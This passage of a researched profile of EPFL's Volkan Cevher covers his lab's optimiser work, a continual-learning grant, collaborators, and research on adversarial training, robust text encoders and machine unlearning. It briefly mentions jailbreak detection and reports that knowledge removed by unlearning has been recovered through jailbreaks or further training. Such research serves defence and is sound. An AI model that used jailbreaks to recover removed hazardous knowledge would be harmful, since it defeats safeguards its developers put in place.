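Lower is better. On a geometric average, the best model gave the correct next piece of text about 15 per cent more probability than the Adam model did and about 3 per cent more than the Muon model did.

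Part of that advantage probably comes from reusing a small model's settings on larger ones. Adam's and Muon's best step sizes change with width, so this put them at a disadvantage. Muon tuned directly on the largest model in the width test reached 2.988, against 2.984 for unconstrained Scion, a difference that may be due to chance. The evidence that Scion takes less compute to tune is therefore stronger than the evidence that it trains better models than Muon when both are well tuned.

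Cevher had worked on a close relative of this method ten years earlier. In three papers from 2015, he, David Carlson and others developed stochastic spectral descent, which also takes steps shaped by the spectral norm but makes them longer when the gradient is larger. They found that it could speed up the training of deep networks considerably. The idea drew new attention in 2024, when Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse showed that Shampoo, a prize-winning optimiser, reduces to it without the running accumulation of past gradients.

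The Swiss National Science Foundation, the Hasler Foundation's programme on responsible AI and the US Army Research Office funded the 2025 work, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre granted time on its Alps computer. The US Army had also sponsored Cevher's vehicle tracker almost twenty years earlier.

### Continual learning from 2027

The Advanced Grant project is called ARC, for Algorithms and Representations for Continual Learning. Continual learning means training a model on changing data and goals without it losing abilities it already has. According to EPFL's *Open positions*, ARC will study how to do this while making better use of computation. The research will combine optimisation, reinforcement learning, game theory and the study of how models represent data, and include experiments on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI systems.

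A model with two weights illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the first task requires w₁ = 1 and the second requires w₁ + w₂ = 0. After learning the first task, the model is at (1, 0). Gradient descent on the second task's squared error changes both weights equally and ends at (0.5, −0.5), so the model partly forgets the first task, even though (1, −1) would have satisfied both. The final weights depend on the optimiser as well as the data, which is one reason an optimisation laboratory might study the problem.

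Retraining on all the old and new data would avoid the forgetting, but it would repeat computation that the model's developers had already paid for. *PhD students for ARC*, a notice from ELLIS, the European network of AI researchers of which Cevher is a fellow, lists building on that earlier computation as one of the project's aims.

ARC has no results yet. In November 2026, LIONS was still recruiting doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers for it. EPFL gives the project's CORDIS number as 101267868. Neither recruitment notice includes the size of the grant, but Advanced Grants pay up to €2.5 million over five years, according to the ERC's *Advanced Grant*.

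## Who has he worked with, and what is on record about AI safety?

In August 2026, EPFL listed nine current doctoral students at LIONS and 22 who had finished. Anastasios Kyrillidis finished first, in 2014, and five finished in 2026.

Ilija Bogunovic, who finished in 2019, now works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people want. In 2026 he won a Starting Grant of his own at the University of Basel, according to the European Research Council's *ERC Starting Grants 2026 List of Principal Investigators* (2026). His project, AlgoAlign, is about aligning language models with people whose preferences differ. If 60 per cent of the people rating a model's answers prefer short ones and 40 per cent prefer long ones, training on the pooled ratings may give everyone short answers. At LIONS he worked on a different kind of reliability. He wrote at least four papers with Cevher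 and Jonathan Scarlett, a postdoctoral researcher there, in 2017 and 2018, including one on optimisation that holds up against an adversary.

Alp Yurtsever, the first author of the SketchyCGAL paper, also finished in 2019. Umeå University in Sweden lists his later work on computer vision and on federated learning, which trains a model across many devices without collecting their data in one place. It also lists a 2021 optimisation paper that he wrote with Cevher and others. Kyrillidis, who led the laboratory's survey of structured sparsity, took a postdoctoral position at the University of Texas at Austin. The 2026 graduates have little later work yet. They include Thomas Pethick, who led the work on Scion, and Elias Abad Rocamora, who led much of the laboratory's research on attacks that alter text.

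ML Anthology's *Cevher, Volkan* lists 189 of his papers from machine learning conferences and journals, which gives a fair idea of his regular co-authors. Among those from outside his laboratory, Panayotis Mertikopoulos and Olivier Fercoq each appear at least seven times. Mertikopoulos worked with him mostly on learning in games and optimisation with noisy data, and Fercoq mostly on problems with constraints, including the conditional gradient methods that led to SketchyCGAL. Kfir Levy appears at least five times, on algorithms that set their own step sizes. Grigorios Chrysos, Fanghui Liu and Stratis Skoulakis also appear often, but they were postdoctoral researchers at LIONS. Shoham Sabach and Mingyi Hong have been recurring co-authors since 2024. Hong, like Cevher, has both a university post and a position at Amazon.

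### The Amazon role

Cevher's EPFL profile lists him as an Amazon Scholar, while Amazon's author page for him gives his title as "Academic Research Consultant". Neither page gives a starting date, team or duties, and the amount of time he spends on the work is not public. The Amazon Scholars programme lets academics work for the company part-time or during a sabbatical. According to Amazon Science's *Amazon Scholars*, they may advise business leaders, solve specific technical problems or guide junior researchers.

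Cevher was at Amazon by February 2025, when *LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) listed him under both Amazon AGI and EPFL. He had probably started earlier, because he and his six co-authors on an October 2024 paper on the same subject all co-wrote *LUME* too. Amazon says its AGI (artificial general intelligence) organisation builds the company's most advanced models and the capabilities that let AI agents act in the digital and physical worlds.

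An Amazon job advertisement, *Principal Applied Scientist, AGI Foundations*, places a group called AGI Foundations within Amazon AGI. Neither of Cevher's two profile pages places him in this group, and the papers name only Amazon AGI.

### Why the usual adversarial training falls short

Cevher has made no known public statement on AI risk, alignment or regulation in a talk, interview, social media post or open letter. His record on AI safety consists of technical research. The best-known part concerns adversarial training, in which a model is trained on inputs altered to make it fail, so that it resists such alterations. ML Anthology lists a 2025 paper on detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, and a 2026 paper on aligning language models over several steps.

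An image classifier can mistake one object for another after changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers usually describe the defence as a game. An attacker chooses a small change η to the image x, and a defender chooses the model's weights θ:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖η‖ ≤ ε of error(x + η) ],

where the error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The game is zero-sum, since whatever the attacker gains the defender loses. But the error jumps between 0 and 1, so its gradient gives neither player a direction to move in. In practice both players therefore use a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer.

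Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this substitution works for the defender but not for the attacker. The cross-entropy is, up to a constant factor, an upper bound on the error, so the defender can force the error down by lowering the cross-entropy. Raising it doesn't force the error up, so the attacker can maximize the cross-entropy and still not fool the model.

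For example, take a model with ten categories and an attacker who can produce either of two results:

- **Result A:** the right answer has probability 0.11, one wrong answer has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each. The cross-entropy is 2.21, but the model still picks the right answer.
- **Result B:** the right answer has 0.49 and one wrong answer has 0.51. The cross-entropy is only 0.71, but the model is now wrong.

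An attacker who maximises the cross-entropy picks A and fails. The defender then trains on an image that was never a successful attack.

Robey and colleagues gave the attacker a different objective, the margin

Mⱼ = (score of wrong category j) − (score of the right category).

The attacker looks for the category j and the change η that make this margin largest. If the largest margin is above zero, the model is wrong; otherwise, no allowed change can fool it. In the example, using the probabilities as scores, the largest margin is −0.01 for A and 0.02 for B, so the attacker now picks B. The defender still minimises the cross-entropy, so the players now have different objectives and the game is no longer zero-sum.

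The proof assumes that the attacker finds the largest possible margin. In a deep network, a few gradient steps may miss it, so the guarantee does not fully carry over to the algorithm, BETA ("best targeted attack"). BETA attacks each wrong category separately and keeps the most successful attempt, so with ten categories it runs nine attacks per image instead of one.

### What the new game achieved

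The researchers tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and let the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They were particularly interested in robust overfitting, in which a model's accuracy on attacked images peaks during training and then falls. The table shows the percentage of attacked test images that each model classified correctly, at its best point and at the end of training. PGD and APGD are standard attacks, and PGD is also the name of the usual training method. All four methods used ten attack steps in training.

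| Training method | PGD attack, best | PGD attack, end | APGD attack, best | APGD attack, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.7 | 39.9 | 44.4 | 42.6 |
| TRADES | 47.9 | 42.3 | 43.3 | 41.3 |
| MART | 49.1 | 41.1 | 45.0 | 42.9 |
| BETA | 45.7 | 45.4 | 44.3 | 44.1 |

BETA almost eliminated the fall, which supports the paper's claim that the usual objective causes it. But it did not make the best model more robust. The older methods do about as well if training stops at the right moment, and all of them still misclassify more than half of the attacked images. At the end of training, BETA led PGD by 5.5 points under one attack and 1.5 under the other. BETA scored higher with 20 attack steps, but it then used more computation than the others.

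BETA can also test the robustness of models that other people have trained. On nine leading models, its robustness estimates came within 0.17 points of those from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that uses many more steps and several restarts. However, an existing targeted attack with the same number of steps as BETA did as well or very slightly better on all nine. The paper's main value is therefore its explanation of why attacks aimed at specific wrong answers work better, a pattern other researchers had already observed in practice.

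The paper won a best paper award at AdvML-Frontiers, a 2023 workshop on adversarial machine learning, and appeared in 2024 at ICLR, one of the field's main conferences. Alexander Robey, one of its two lead authors, made it a chapter of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). Poorya Mianjy and Raman Arora studied a similar change to the attacker's objective for problems with two categories and proved that training converges. Later work at LIONS extended adversarial training to mislabelled training data and to text.

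### Robustness to altered text

Many image generators and search tools rely on CLIP, a model that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture's embedding is close to its caption's. Researchers had already made the part of CLIP that processes images more robust. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann et al., 2025), a collaboration between LIONS and the University of Tübingen, did the same for the part that processes text.

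Their method, LEAF, trains a new text encoder f so that a caption S′ with a typo gets nearly the same embedding as the original encoder f₀ gave the correct caption S:

min over f of the sum of [ max over S′ of ‖f₀(S) − f(S′)‖² ],

where S′ differs from S by at most k inserted, deleted or replaced characters. Because the target is the original embedding, the new encoder can replace the old one in an image generator without any retraining of the rest.

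Finding the worst typo for every caption would take too long. LEAF tries a space at 50 random positions, keeps the position that does the most damage, and then tries 50 random characters there. This took 3.2 seconds for a batch of 128 sentences, compared with 15.2 seconds for the fastest version of an earlier attack from the same laboratory, and the resulting models were almost equally robust. LEAF also excludes typos that create a new English word, because turning "cat" into "bat" changes the caption's meaning and should therefore change its embedding. Text training without this rule lowered CLIP's accuracy at classifying images from 74.7 to 65.5 per cent.

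When the models sorted news stories by topic, an attacker who could change one character reduced the standard model's accuracy to 44.5 per cent and the LEAF model's to 63.3 per cent. Training on random typos raised accuracy by 9.9 points and training on the most harmful ones raised it by 18.7, so about half of the improvement came from exposure to typos of any kind. The method covers only changes to characters; the authors left out attacks that swap whole words because these often change the meaning of the sentence.

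### When unlearning goes too far

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of specific data or knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. A developer may need it because someone has asked to have their personal data deleted, or because a model contains too much information about making weapons. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses training on the data to be removed (the "forget set") so that the model gets worse at it. Developers often combine this with ordinary training on the data they want to keep.

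Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, all of them at LIONS, argued that this often aims at the wrong target. The ideal result is the model that retraining without the forget set would have produced, and such a model need not do badly on that set. If the n forgotten examples are a random sample, the retrained model has simply never seen them, so they are like any other new data. Its accuracy on them and on new data differs by ε or more with probability at most

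2e^(−2nε²).

For 1,000 forgotten images, the chance of a gap of five percentage points is at most about 1.3 per cent. If the retrained model would classify 90 per cent of new images correctly, it would also get about 90 per cent of the forgotten ones right. Pushing accuracy on the forgotten images towards zero therefore moves the model away from the ideal.

They derived a formula for a simplified logistic regression that shows how ascent can go wrong from the first step. Suppose that 110 of 1,000 training examples contain a feature that points to the right answer, and that 10 of these are among 200 examples to be forgotten. The weight on the feature grows with its share of the data, which is 11 per cent at the start. After retraining on the remaining 800 examples, the share would be 100 out of 800, or 12.5 per cent, so the weight should rise. Ascent subtracts the feature's share of the forget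 set, 5 per cent, from that 12.5 per cent, leaving an effective share of 7.5 per cent. The weight therefore falls, and stopping early doesn't help.

They also tested the method on image classifiers, comparing the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most settings either changed little or badly damaged the model. A few worked, and one group of these forgot 0.2 per cent of the data, but this took about a quarter as much computation as retraining. With only ten random images to forget, plain ascent sometimes succeeded too, but a developer would have needed to know the right step size and stopping point in advance.

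Ascent doesn't always fail. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a single step can remove one training example from simple networks under certain assumptions. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, overstates the result of Mavrothalassitis and colleagues when it credits them with proving that ascent systematically fails in networks with more parameters than they need. Their theory mostly concerns random forget sets and simple models, and the evidence from deep networks is experimental.

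### Unlearning in language models

Cevher has worked on unlearning in language models mostly with colleagues at Amazon. In *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024) combined gradient ascent on the forget set with gradient descent on the retained data, and scaled the two gradients to the same length so that neither could dominate. The LIONS critique therefore applies to a family of methods that Cevher had helped to develop a year earlier, although the critique's experiments did not include language models.

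Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, gave forgetting priority instead. Let f be the forget loss, which is low when the model has forgotten, and r the retain loss, which is low when it still does well on everything else. BLUR looks for the lowest r among the models that make f as low as possible. At each step it moves against the direction

u = γ∇f + ∇r − (⟨∇f, ∇r⟩ / ‖∇f‖²) ∇f,

where γ is a positive constant. The last term removes the part of the retain gradient that lies along the forget gradient. Suppose ∇f = (1, 0) and ∇r = (−2, 1). Their plain sum is (−1, 1), and a step against it would undo some of the forgetting. With γ = 1, BLUR's direction is (1, 1), and a small step against it lowers f, although it raises r for the moment. For f the authors mostly used a loss whose pull weakens as the unwanted text becomes less likely, because the loss in plain ascent has no lower limit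 and can wreck the model.

One of their tests used a language model with 7 billion parameters and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that measures hazardous knowledge. RMU is an earlier method that scrambles the model's internal representation of hazardous text. The method in the last row combines RMU's losses with BLUR's update. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | Biology (lower is better) | Cybersecurity (lower is better) | General knowledge (higher is better) |
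|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| BLUR with RMU's losses | 26.9 | 26.6 | 57.0 |

The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. BLUR brought the model's score close to that and lowered its general knowledge score by about one point. RMU already produced most of the improvement over the original model.

The results were more mixed when the task was to forget a set of news articles. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model's knowledge of them fell from 63.9 to 29.0, while its score on the articles it was meant to keep fell from 55.2 to 46.7. A model retrained without the unwanted articles scored 33.1 and 55.0. BLUR made the model worse on the forgotten articles than if it had never seen them, the kind of overshoot that the LIONS paper warned about. This may not matter to a developer who wants to remove a model's ability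 to help with weapons. It matters more for personal data, because unusually poor answers can reveal that the data were once in the training set. On the benchmark's measure of such leaks, where 0 is ideal, the model scored −99.8 before BLUR and 109.5 after.

Other methods have had similar trouble. *LUME*, the benchmark from February 2025, tests whether models can forget invented short novels, invented biographies containing sensitive details, and biographies of real people. In *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), an open competition on removing sensitive content from language models, most entries had difficulty removing all the targeted content while keeping the model useful. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the field as in its early stages, without settled ways to define or measure success.

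Low scores also do not prove that the model has lost the knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues noted that other researchers had recovered supposedly forgotten information through jailbreaks or a little further training, but they did not test BLUR against either in their main results. *SAUL* (2026), which presents a later unlearning method, cites BLUR, the 2024 method, and work on making unlearning withstand further training.
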